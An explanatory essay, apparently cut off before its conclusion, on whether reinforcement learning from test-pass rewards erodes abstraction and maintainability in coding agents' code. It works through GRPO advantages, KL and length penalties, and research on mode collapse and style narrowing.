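# Does training coding agents to pass tests make their code less abstract and harder to maintain?

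## How coding agents are trained, and what maintainable code is

A coding agent is a large language model that reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands until it has finished a task, usually fixing a bug or adding a feature. Developers train these models in several stages. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score comes largely from automated tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results.

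Tests check whether code works now. The owners of a project also care how hard the code will be to change, since a program that lasts for years goes through thousands of changes. Some people expect that training agents on test results will gradually weaken the coding habits that keep code easy to change.

### From human code to test rewards

Coding agents are usually trained in three stages, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which is the order followed in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and code, most of it written by people. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), 35% of them code. Reflection removed machine-generated files and bundled copies of other people's libraries. When several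 repositories contained the same file, it kept the copy from the most popular one. Its other filters for source files used criteria such as file size, line length and repetitive content, which have little to do with design, so the model learns from both well-organised and badly organised human code.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples. For agents, these mostly teach format, such as how to call a tool or lay out an answer. People or models can write the examples. Reflection generated them with an earlier version of its own model and filtered them for correctness and quality. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) ran an open 72-billion-parameter model ten times on each task, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and fine-tuned on those. Selection by tests can therefore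 begin before reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to attribute an effect to reinforcement learning alone.

Reinforcement learning then produces most of the gain in test scores. In the experiment by Golubev and colleagues, the model solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, before this training. It solved 20% after fine-tuning and 39% after reinforcement learning. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) went from 23% to 42% with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 tasks and no fine-tuning.

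A training task consists of a past snapshot of a repository, a description of the change someone wants, and tests. Many tasks come from changes that developers made. Reflection runs the tests on the code before and after the developers' change. Some tests must fail before the change and pass after it, which shows that they detect it. Others must pass both times, and these check that existing features still work.

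A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In the setup that Golubev and colleagues used, the model receives the text of the issue and replies with a command, such as listing a directory, searching for a name, opening a file, replacing some lines or running a script. It reads the output and chooses its next command, often for dozens of steps, until it submits. The training system then runs the tests on the final patch. The median rollout in Reflection's run took about 12 minutes, and the whole run produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Often the agent never sees the tests that decide its score, which are called hidden tests.

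Golubev and colleagues start from a reward of 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not. This is an outcome reward, a single score for the final result, regardless of how the model reached it. Together AI used the same rule with a five-minute limit on running the tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers and found that rewards from running the code dominate, while goals such as readability are hard to express as a single number. Some laboratories do add terms to the reward for length or coding style.

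### The objective and the update

Write *x* for a task, *τ* for a rollout, *π* for the model with parameters *θ*, and *R* for the reward. Training looks for parameters that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,\tau)\right]$$

This expression is the model's average score over all its attempts at the tasks. It includes no later task. If it did, the reward would look more like *R(x₁, τ₁) + R(x₂, τ₂)*, where the second attempt starts from the code the first one left behind. In per-task training, each task starts from its own snapshot, so the reward doesn't include any extra work the patch would make for the next programmer. Golubev and colleagues' formal statement of the problem includes a discount factor for delayed rewards, but it covers only delays between steps of a single rollout, which ends when the agent submits. Some tests check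 that existing behaviour still works, but nothing tests the code against changes that nobody has asked for yet.

One exception, *WEAVE* (2026), joins dependent changes from a project's history into one larger task and gives credit for partial progress that respects the dependencies. It still doesn't account for anything that happens after the last change in the task.

To turn scores into an update, many laboratories use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close variant. The model makes several rollouts of the same task, and training compares each with the group's average. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, the advantage is

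$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G), \qquad \text{optionally divided by } \operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

A positive advantage makes every token the model wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If three rollouts pass in a group of ten, the size Golubev and colleagues used, the mean reward is 0.3, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.7 and each failing one has −0.3. With a pure pass-or-fail reward, all three passing patches get the same 0.7, however their code is arranged. If all ten pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the spread of rewards inside a group drives the update.

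Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts. When *k* of *G* rollouts pass, the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G*−*k*))/*G*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) bases its comparison of methods on this quantity. With one pass in ten, it is 0.3, and dividing by it raises the passing rollout's advantage from 0.9 to 3.0. With five passes in ten, it is 0.5, and each passing rollout's advantage rises only from 0.5 to 1.0. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a bias towards tasks that are very hard or very easy for the model, and recommends leaving the division out. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, gives another reason to leave it out. Composer 2's reward includes more than correctness, so ten correct rollouts can still receive slightly different rewards, and division would turn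 those small differences into large advantages.

Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here π_ref is a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. It is zero when they agree everywhere. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty applies to any departure from the starting model's behaviour, whether or not it affects the tests.

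The penalty for moving away from the starting model comes from training on human preferences, where a second model predicts the reward and is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from. The penalty was meant to keep outputs within that range, not to preserve coding style. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that inaccurate reward predictions are no longer a concern when a fixed rule checks the answer, and drops the penalty. Together AI also dropped it, to let the model move further from its starting point, while Cursor keeps one. Two agents trained on test results may therefore have differed considerably in how free they were to abandon what they learned from human code.

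### Abstraction and maintainability

The international software standard ISO 25010 (ISO, 2023) lists nine quality characteristics. Maintainability is one of them, and functional correctness, the ability to give accurate results, falls under another. The standard, as quoted by the software-architecture resource arc42, defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product. In practice, that means how easily they can understand the code and change or extend it without breaking something else. Maintainability therefore depends partly on who the maintainers are and what they know.

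Abstraction is one of the main ways to get there. It means putting shared logic behind one function, class or interface, so that programmers write it once and can change it in one place. Suppose a shop's software reads prices as text, such as " 1,200 ", and has to trim the spaces and drop the comma before it can calculate. A programmer in a hurry pastes the rule wherever it is needed:

```python
def order_total(row):
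    return float(row["price"].strip().replace(",", "")) * row["quantity"]

def refund_due(row):
    return float(row["price"].strip().replace(",", "")) - row["fee"]

def tax_owed(row):
    return float(row["price"].strip().replace(",", "")) * row["tax_rate"]
```

Another programmer writes the rule once, as a helper:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.strip().replace(",", ""))

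def order_total(row):
    return parse_price(row["price"]) * row["quantity"]

def refund_due(row):
    return parse_price(row["price"]) - row["fee"]

def tax_owed(row):
    return parse_price(row["price"]) * row["tax_rate"]
```

Both versions return the same numbers for the same rows, so tests of these three functions give them the same score. If a supplier starts sending prices as "$1,200", the second version needs one edit, to `parse_price`. The first needs three, and a programmer who misses the copy in `tax_owed` leaves that function to crash when it reads a dollar sign. The usual name for this kind of deferred extra work is *technical debt*, which *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) defines as the burden that a change meeting an immediate need can place on future work.

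Duplicated code can cause bugs when a programmer changes one copy and misses another. In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2017) searched five software systems, four of them commercial, for near-duplicate passages and asked the developers about more than 700 groups of them. The developers confirmed 107 faults. In one case, someone had added a check for missing data to one copy of a function but not to the other, which could still crash.

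Abstraction can also be overdone. Imagine that refunds later need to accept blank prices, and tax needs to reject negative ones. If the programmers keep everything in `parse_price`, it needs a switch for each caller, and anyone who edits it for refunds has to think about tax. The three pasted lines would have been easier to maintain, because the rules only happened to look alike. A general framework built for a second use that never arrives also adds code to read without making any change easier. An abstraction helps when the programmer has correctly predicted which things will change together, and the number of helpers and classes is weak evidence of that.

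### Measures that stand in for maintainability

Since maintainability concerns changes that have not happened yet, most studies measure something about the code as it stands. Three measures are common.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. For ordinary code, it is the number of decision points plus one, so a function with no branches scores 1 and each `if` or loop adds 1. Code with a high score tends to be hard to follow and hard to test fully. But a long, flat list of simple cases also scores high, though it is easy to read. Splitting a tangled function into ten pieces gives each piece a lower score, but the code is still tangled. In the price example, every function in both versions scores 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish them.

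Code duplication is the share of code that repeats other code. Detection tools usually ignore names and formatting, and some, like the one Juergens and colleagues built, also accept near-matches. They also set a minimum length, so a one-line rule pasted three times would normally be too short to count. Duplication is also less closely linked to harm than the example suggests. Juergens and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about half of the duplicates in several open-source systems changed together, which may mean that many of them were independent all along. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) looked at three Java systems in one company and found faults in 17% of the near-duplicates, but the developers had changed most of these together, apparently because in some cases they knew about the copies. A duplicate is a nuisance even when everybody knows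 about it, but it becomes dangerous when the next editor doesn't find it.

Static-analysis tools inspect code without running it and warn about suspicious patterns, such as an unused variable, a value that might be missing, or a function with too many parameters. The number of warnings depends heavily on which rules the project has turned on. Many warnings are harmless, and a poor division of a program into parts may trigger none.

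Some newer work combines such counts, for example into structural erosion (how much of a codebase's complexity sits in functions that are already highly complex) and verbosity (how many of its lines are duplicated or wasteful). These measures are still proxies for maintainability. A more direct test is to attempt the next change to the code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) gives an agent a follow-on task in a codebase where either a person or an agent wrote the previous patch, and compares how often the agent succeeds in each case.

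### The causal question

Even a clean result from that kind of experiment would show only that agents write code that is harder to build on than people's code, not that the reward for passing tests is the cause. The model may instead have learned bad habits from poor human code in pretraining. It may also have too little information about the project, or have instructions to keep its changes small.

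The question is whether per-task training on test results makes a model write less abstract or less maintainable code than it would have written without that training. The natural comparison is between saved versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning, on the same tasks. The later version solves more of them, so a fair comparison also has to separate how the code is organised from whether it works. Training the same model with a different reward, one that favours code that is easy to change later, answers a slightly different question. Code could improve during ordinary test-based training and still end up worse than it would have been under that other reward. In that case, training would have missed an opportunity to improve the code further, but it wouldn't have made the code worse.

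## The case that per-task rewards wear away abstraction

The argument against per-task test rewards is that training scores a patch before abstraction can help. Writing a shared function takes extra work now, and the benefit comes only when someone changes the code later.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code-search tool that an agent builds in five stages. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic at the first stage has to rewrite it at the second and again at the fifth. An agent that starts with a general interface for parsers, the components that read each language, can add every new language through that interface.

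Suppose a laboratory used only the first stage as a training task. The general design requires more code, which gives the agent more chances to make mistakes. The task ends before anyone asks for JavaScript, so the general design gets the same reward as the other design if both pass the tests, and less if the extra code breaks something. Training strengthens whatever gets more reward, so it never strengthens the general design for being general, and it may weaken it. Over millions of rollouts, the habit of writing general designs that the model learned from human code could fade.

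Tests of behaviour can miss real differences between patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a C++ project in which the agent has to send every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest straight to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the current output would pass either version. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file, and the rest will still go to the screen. The example doesn't show where the model picked up the habit.

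### Drift and pressure

There is a weak version of the argument, in which the reward is indifferent to abstraction, and a strong one, in which the reward counts against it. A small calculation separates them. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes a helper and not a pasted copy, and let *R*_helper and *R*_paste be the average rewards for each. Write *z* for the log-odds of a helper, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), which training can move up or down. The average reward changes with *z* at the rate

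$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{helper}} - R_{\text{paste}})$$

If pasted code gets a higher average reward than helpers, the slope is negative and training exerts directed pressure that makes helpers rarer. If the average rewards are equal, the slope is zero and training does not push toward either.

Even with a zero slope, the habit can change, because training estimates the slope from a handful of rollouts. Suppose that in one group of eight, three of the four rollouts with helpers pass and only two of the four with pasted code do. The update then makes helpers more likely, even if the difference was luck. The next group may push the other way, but over a long run these chance updates can add up and change how often the model writes helpers, a process called neutral drift. If a habit becomes rare, it appears in fewer rollouts, so later updates have little chance to bring it back.

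In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described the source of this noise. When an attempt succeeds, he said, training also reinforces the wrong turns the model took before it found the answer. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A coding habit that happens to appear in successful attempts gets the same boost as the line that fixed the bug. Cursor's report describes a possible example, a model that began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments.

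Drift has no preferred direction, so it could leave a model writing more helpers than it did at the start, or even too many. Its effects should also differ from one training run to the next, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model should limit them. Directed pressure should push models the same way wherever laboratories use similar rewards. If models from several unrelated laboratories all lose the same habit, drift is a poor explanation. The strong version therefore needs something in the reward that favours pasted code, and two plausible candidates are a penalty for effort and the risk of failing the tests.

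### Eight rollouts that all pass

Suppose eight rollouts of one task all pass. Four paste existing logic where they need it and use 400 tokens each. The other four move the logic into a helper, which requires finding and editing the other places that use it, and use 600 tokens each.

With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight versions get an advantage of zero. With an added penalty of 0.0001 per token, the pasted versions score 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and the versions with helpers score 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. The average is 0.95, so the pasted versions get an advantage of +0.01 and the versions with helpers get −0.01. The standard deviation is also 0.01, so a training recipe that divides by it turns these advantages into +1 and −1.

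| Group of eight | Rewards | Advantages | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass, no charge for length | 1 (pasted), 1 (helper) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| All pass, 0.0001 per token | 0.96 (pasted), 0.94 (helper) | +0.01, −0.01 | +1, −1 |
| Four pass, four fail, no charge | 1 (pass), 0 (fail) | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |

After division, the update discourages a working helper exactly as strongly as it discourages a patch that fails the tests in an evenly split group. Without division, it would discourage the helper only one-fiftieth as strongly as the failing patch.

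Making the penalty smaller doesn't help much. A penalty of 0.00001 per token still gives advantages of +1 and −1, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the reward differences. The advantage of a rollout that writes a helper also becomes more negative as helpers become rarer. If only one of the eight rollouts writes a helper, its advantage after dividing by the standard deviation is about −2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to fail.

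This effect depends on all eight rollouts passing. If one of the four helper rollouts failed, the gap between passing and failing would make up most of the standard deviation. The pasted versions would then get about +0.40 and the three working helpers about +0.34, so the model would learn mainly to avoid the failure. Fully passing groups are rare early in training and common later. If each rollout has a 50% chance of passing, all eight pass in 0.4% of groups; at 90%, all eight pass in 43%. So the pressure should grow as the model improves, unless the developers drop tasks that it always solves.

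Cursor left the division by the standard deviation out of Composer 2's training because of groups in which every rollout passes. It also removed GRPO's division by rollout length, which biases the update. With that division, a 400-token rollout counts one and a half times as much as a 600-token one, whether they pass or fail. If rollouts with pasted code pass as often as those with helpers, these effects cancel on average, so I expect the division by the standard deviation to matter more for abstraction.

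Division amplifies whatever difference is left in the group, so it can also favour abstraction. If the reward included a bonus of 0.03 for avoiding duplication, the versions with helpers would score 0.97 and the pasted versions 0.96. After division, these would become +1 and −1, so a lead of 0.01 would reverse the whole update. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) keeps the division and bases half of the total reward on an automatic code-quality score, so the model still learns something about quality from a group in which every program passes.

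Charges for effort do exist in practice. Composer 2's reward subtracts a penalty of the form

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The input *x* combines the tokens the model spends on thinking, on tool calls and on its final message with the tokens that the tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The cost of one more unit of effort is (1+*kx*)^(−*q*), which falls as *x* grows. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, an extra unit costs half as much at *x* = 3 as it does at the start. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would answer easy requests quickly and still think for longer about hard ones.

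This penalises extra design work most on short tasks, where it has the least time to be useful. Even reusing an existing helper takes tokens, since the agent has to search for it and read the files it finds. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different scheme, in which the task score carries the most weight and fixed rules penalise inefficient behaviour whether or not the attempt succeeds. The report attributes a reduction in token use to the full reward. Neither report measures the effect on helpers or duplication, so it is still an inference that these penalties lead to pasted code.

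### When refactoring puts the tests at risk

Training can discourage abstraction even without a length penalty. Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, but every extra edit could break something. Suppose, for illustration, that a patch that pastes the logic passes 95% of the time, and one that also refactors the surrounding code passes 90% of the time. If the model uses each approach half the time, the average reward is 0.925, so the average advantages are +0.025 for pasting and −0.025 for refactoring. This effect is two and a half times the raw effect of the length penalty in the earlier example.

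In about half of the groups of eight, every rollout would pass and the update would be zero. Training would discourage refactoring only through the other half, where refactored patches would make up a larger share of the failures than of all patches.

Some of those failures would be real bugs, such as a caller the agent didn't update. Others would be the fault of the tests. If a hidden test imports a function by its old name, a patch that sensibly moves or renames the function will fail even though the program works. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, calls a correct solution that fails the tests a false negative, and points out that false negatives penalise correct behaviour during training. Pasted code leaves the old names in place, so it fails this way less often.

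After the length penalty, pasting earns an average reward of 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91 and refactoring earns 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, so per-task training favours pasting by 0.07. Suppose that refactoring also raises the chance of passing the next task on the same code from 80% to 90%. A reward that covered both tasks would add 0.10 to the refactored version relative to the pasted one, and so favour refactoring by 0.03. Per-task training misses this benefit because it discards the code after the first task.

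### Who holds the view

Karpathy (2025) is the best-known critic, though his remarks cover more than abstraction. In October 2025, he wrote that he didn't know what laboratories were doing to models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions". An exception is a signal that something has gone wrong in a program, and it normally stops the program unless other code handles it. His joke example was an agent that adds far too many safety checks to a simple division.

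The incentive behind this complaint is easy to infer, since a crash during the tests can lose the whole reward, while a needless check adds a few tokens at most. But the complaint is about too much code, and a penalty on length should produce less, so the post is stronger evidence for the general idea that rewards shape style than for the specific claim about helpers. In the same month, Karpathy also told Patel that the models kept misreading his unusual codebase because they remembered too many typical ways of doing things from the internet, which points to pretraining as another cause.

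Karpathy addressed abstraction more directly in an April 2026 talk, and he published an AI-edited transcript of it. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) describes model-written code as sometimes bloated, copy-pasted, brittle and awkwardly abstracted. He suggests that models' taste isn't improving because reinforcement learning probably includes no reward for it, or not a good enough one. Models failed when he asked them to keep simplifying a small program for training language models. He thinks nothing fundamental prevents a fix and the laboratories just haven't made one yet. His explanation is an experienced programmer's guess, and he doesn't compare a model before and after training.

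*Training Against Slop* (2026), by Cosine, a company that sells a coding agent, argues that developers usually optimise models for short-term tests. As an example, it says that copying a function instead of importing it can be the easiest way to pass. Cosine's engineers say they saw models write oversized patches and reimplement functions that the project already had. Cosine was promoting a model it had trained to avoid these faults, so it had a commercial interest in making this argument.

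Robeyns and Aitchison make a similar case in an academic paper. They write that rewards based on running code "lack any notion of software quality", and they list maintainability first among the missing qualities. They also say that poor code quality often stems from this kind of training. That causal claim needs separate evidence, because how the reward works only establishes that it doesn't measure quality.

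The software engineer Bryan Cantrill reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning reinforcement learning. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that people develop crisp abstractions partly because their time is limited and they don't want to waste it on the consequences of clumsy ones. Work takes a language model no effort, so the model keeps adding code. A per-task length penalty would not solve this, because programmers write helpers to save effort on later tasks. The penalty would discourage the extra code that a helper needs now and ignore the later work that the helper would save.

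### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if tasks end before an abstraction saves more work than it took to write. Suppose a helper takes 200 extra tokens to write, and each later change to the shared rule takes 150 more tokens if the code contains three pasted copies instead. Pasting uses 200 fewer tokens overall if the task involves no later changes, and 50 fewer if it involves one. With two changes, the helper uses 100 fewer, so even a plain length penalty favours it.

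Many familiar tasks fall on the short side of that line. Cursor reports that the median reference solution changes only 7 to 10 lines in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart, compared with 181 lines in Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' real coding sessions. These benchmarks test finished models, but *The Verification Horizon* describes tasks of the SWE-bench kind as a major source of synthetic training data for coding. The number of lines is also only a rough guide to whether the agent has to build on its own earlier decisions before the reward arrives. A large patch may never return to the same rule, and a debugging session may rewrite the same ten lines five times.

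The other assumption is that nothing else in the reward encourages code quality. This fits some training recipes well, such as *CodeMidas* (2026), which trains agents with GRPO on the results of generated tests and uses no learned model to judge the patch. *The Verification Horizon* notes that many researchers regard pass-or-fail tests as the most reliable reward for such tasks, and that automated pipelines can produce them in large numbers.

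Other developers reward more than passing tests. Composer 2's training includes rewards for coding style, and Cognition, the company behind the FrontierCode benchmark, says it trained its SWE-1.5 model to write clean, maintainable code with fewer unnecessary error handlers. A reward can also reflect human habits indirectly. Masud and colleagues describe SWE-RL, a method that replaces test results with a score for how closely the model's patch resembles a reference patch. If the developer who wrote the reference added a helper, a model that does the same may score higher. The argument is much weaker for systems like these, though how much weaker depends on the size of the extra reward and what it measures.

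Even a reward for quality may not favour new abstractions. Lu and colleagues' benchmark marks down unnecessary refactoring, because maintainers want a patch to stay within its purpose. Cosine rewards small patches as well as the reuse of existing abstractions. Both rules make sense for reviewing a single change, and together they encourage an agent to call `parse_price` when the function already exists. But an agent that finds three pasted copies of the parsing code and replaces them with a new `parse_price` has to change code that nobody asked it to change. A model trained on such a reward could learn to use the abstractions people have already written and still rarely create its own.

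## The case that the habits survive, or that the reward is not to blame

One can accept that test rewards don't measure maintainability and still doubt that they make code worse. Reinforcement learning may change a model too little to erase the habits it learned from human code. The faults people notice in agents' code may also have other causes, such as faults in the human code the agents learned from.

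### How far training moves a model

GRPO trains a model only on its own rollouts, so it can make a style more or less common but can't teach one the model never produces. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model didn't write can teach it to produce text it would otherwise almost never write.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning damage a model's existing abilities. They trained many copies of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths, science questions or tool use. Some copies were fine-tuned, and others were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They then tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. As the GRPO copies improved on the new task, their scores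 on these benchmarks hardly changed. The fine-tuned copies reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost some of their old abilities, most of all after training on maths.

The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. The GRPO copies stayed closer to the starting model, which Shenfeld and colleagues traced to learning from the model's own answers. A simpler method, which reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored the wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did.

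They also proved a result for pass-or-fail rewards. Let *p(y)* be the probability that the starting model writes answer *y*, and let *R(y)* be 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Of all the distributions in which every answer passes, the one closest to the starting model is

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,R(y')}$$

Under idealised conditions, training converges to the starting model's distribution of answers with the failing ones filtered out, or to the nearest distribution the network can represent.

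Suppose a model writes a helper in 30% of its patches and pastes code in the rest. As in the earlier example, patches with a helper pass 90% of the time and pasted ones 95%. Filtering out the failing patches leaves helpers in 0.27/(0.27 + 0.665), or 28.9%, of the remainder. Training on those patches would reduce the model's use of helpers by about one percentage point, and the decline would stop there, because no failing patches would remain to filter out.

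Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found other signs that training mostly selects from what a model can already do. They gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models did better with one attempt after reinforcement learning, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one maths run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Code showed the same pattern, including in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 programming problems. The trained models' maths answers were also ones the starting model was already likely to write.

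If training works this way, it can't create a sloppy style, though it could make one the model already had more common. But the drop in score at 256 attempts counts against the view that habits survive, because the trained model no longer finds some solutions it used to find.

Newer results suggest that this loss is avoidable. Cursor reports that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts rose together during training. Composer 2's reward also covers coding style, though, so this result may not carry over to training on tests alone. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the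 starting model. The difference is small, and Zhai and colleagues still attribute it to reweighting strategies the model already had. A best score over several attempts also doesn't show how many different designs those attempts contained.

### Why a small shift can still remove a habit

The benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used measure what a model can do when a problem requires it, not what it does by habit. A model could stop writing helper functions and still keep its HumanEval score.

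A small KL divergence gives little protection to any single habit. Going from a 50% pass rate to 100% requires a divergence of at least log 2, about 0.69. Reducing the share of patches with helper functions from 30% to 5% requires only about 0.20. A model could therefore lose most of the habit with a smaller divergence than learning the task requires.

The filtering result also depends on a pass-or-fail reward. When training includes a KL penalty with weight β, the best possible model multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(Δ*R*/β), where Δ*R* is the difference in their rewards. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) point out in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* that the odds stay the same if the rewards are equal. But the token penalty in the earlier example gave patches with helpers 0.02 less reward. With β at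 0.04, their share falls from 30% to 21%, and with β at 0.001 they practically disappear. A real training run may stop well before reaching that optimum.

Even with equal rewards, ordinary updates favour correct answers that are already common. If a model chooses among whole answers and has a separate adjustable score for each, the expected update to the score of answer *y* is proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-J\big)$$

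where *J* is the average reward. Suppose that 40% of a model's patches pass with pasted code, 10% pass with a helper and 50% fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the updates are 0.20 for pasted code and 0.05 for helpers. Pasted code gains four times as fast, although both earn the same reward. The log-odds calculation in the previous section showed no such push because it contained no failing answers whose probability the two styles could take over. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a toy model with three correct answers, where the one that was most likely at the start ended up with most of the probability.

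Chance can have the same effect when two styles start out equal. Li and colleagues simulated training with 300 possible answers, including two groups of correct ones. In 832 of 900 runs, the probability of one group fell below 12.5% within 1,000 updates, which means that fewer than one of the eight rollouts in each update would be expected to use it. Only 2.6% of these runs recovered within the next 200 updates. Some of the runs started with one group larger than the other, so chance was not the only cause.

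Real networks narrow in a similar way. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the pretraining data. It included maths solutions in several formats, some in Python code and some in ordinary text. After reinforcement learning on whether the final answer was right, the models wrote almost everything in one format, usually the most accurate one. But in one run with a small model, a less accurate format became dominant and overall accuracy fell. In the larger model, ordinary text became dominant even though it was the least common format at the start and one of the code formats was more accurate. Filtering out wrong answers can't explain those two cases, because it would have favoured the more accurate format.

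One of their small models, which had seen only Python solutions in pretraining, settled on one kind of quotation mark for its docstrings during reinforcement learning. Python treats both kinds alike, so this coding habit changed even though neither kind should have earned more reward.

A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, but the usual form of the penalty has a weakness. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, built a model that wrote SQL database queries in five styles. After GRPO with the usual penalty, most of its answers were in a single style. The penalty averages over what the trained model writes, so a style that has disappeared no longer adds to it. If five styles start out equally common, dropping four of them adds log 5, about 1.61, to the penalty, which at β = 0.04 is only 0.06 of a reward point.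 The researchers also tried a penalty that averages over what the starting model wrote, which grows without limit as any style disappears, and it preserved much more of the variety. They identified styles by the opening words of each answer, so the result is better evidence about presentation than about program design.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found less variety among correct answers after training in 14 of 15 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after one kind of training it did so for only 22. Here, two programs counted as different only if they returned different valid results, so this too leaves open what happened to the design of the code.

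Training can also affect behaviour that the reward never measures. Earlier work found evidence that a single component of the change training makes to a model's weights carries nearly all of the gain in reasoning. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) discarded the other components, and most models got worse at instruction following, general knowledge and safety. The researchers didn't test coding style.

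Narrowing the range of styles a model uses doesn't necessarily favour bad code. If most of its passing patches already use helpers, the same feedback would make helpers more common. A style that loses out becomes improbable but doesn't disappear completely, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes, so the model may still be able to produce it. But project owners mostly get whatever the model writes by default.

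### When clean structure pays off within a task

Training on long tasks may reward abstraction directly. An agent that works on a program for hours has to build on its own code before the tests run. If tangled code makes its later steps fail, rollouts with well-structured code will pass more often, and training will reinforce them. The reward applies to the whole rollout, so a helper written early can get credit for a success much later. In Cursor's training, early work can get this credit even when the task is too long for the model's context window. The model summarizes its work and continues from the summary, and the final reward applies to every token in the chain.

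What matters, again, is how often the agent returns to the same logic. Suppose that writing a helper lowers the chance of getting the first version right from 95% to 90%. Let *b*_helper and *b*_paste be the chances of making each later change correctly. After *n* such changes, the helper gives the better overall pass rate if

$$0.90\,b_{\text{helper}}^{\,n} > 0.95\,b_{\text{paste}}^{\,n}$$

If the helper raises the chance of success on each later change from 80% to 90%, one change is enough for it to raise the overall pass rate, from 76% to 81%. If it raises the chance only from 95% to 96%, it takes six changes to raise the overall pass rate.

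The short fixes typical of SWE-bench Verified probably involve no such return, while the larger changes in Cursor's benchmark could involve several. Building the code-search tool from SlopCodeBench would involve two if the agent completed all five stages in one episode.

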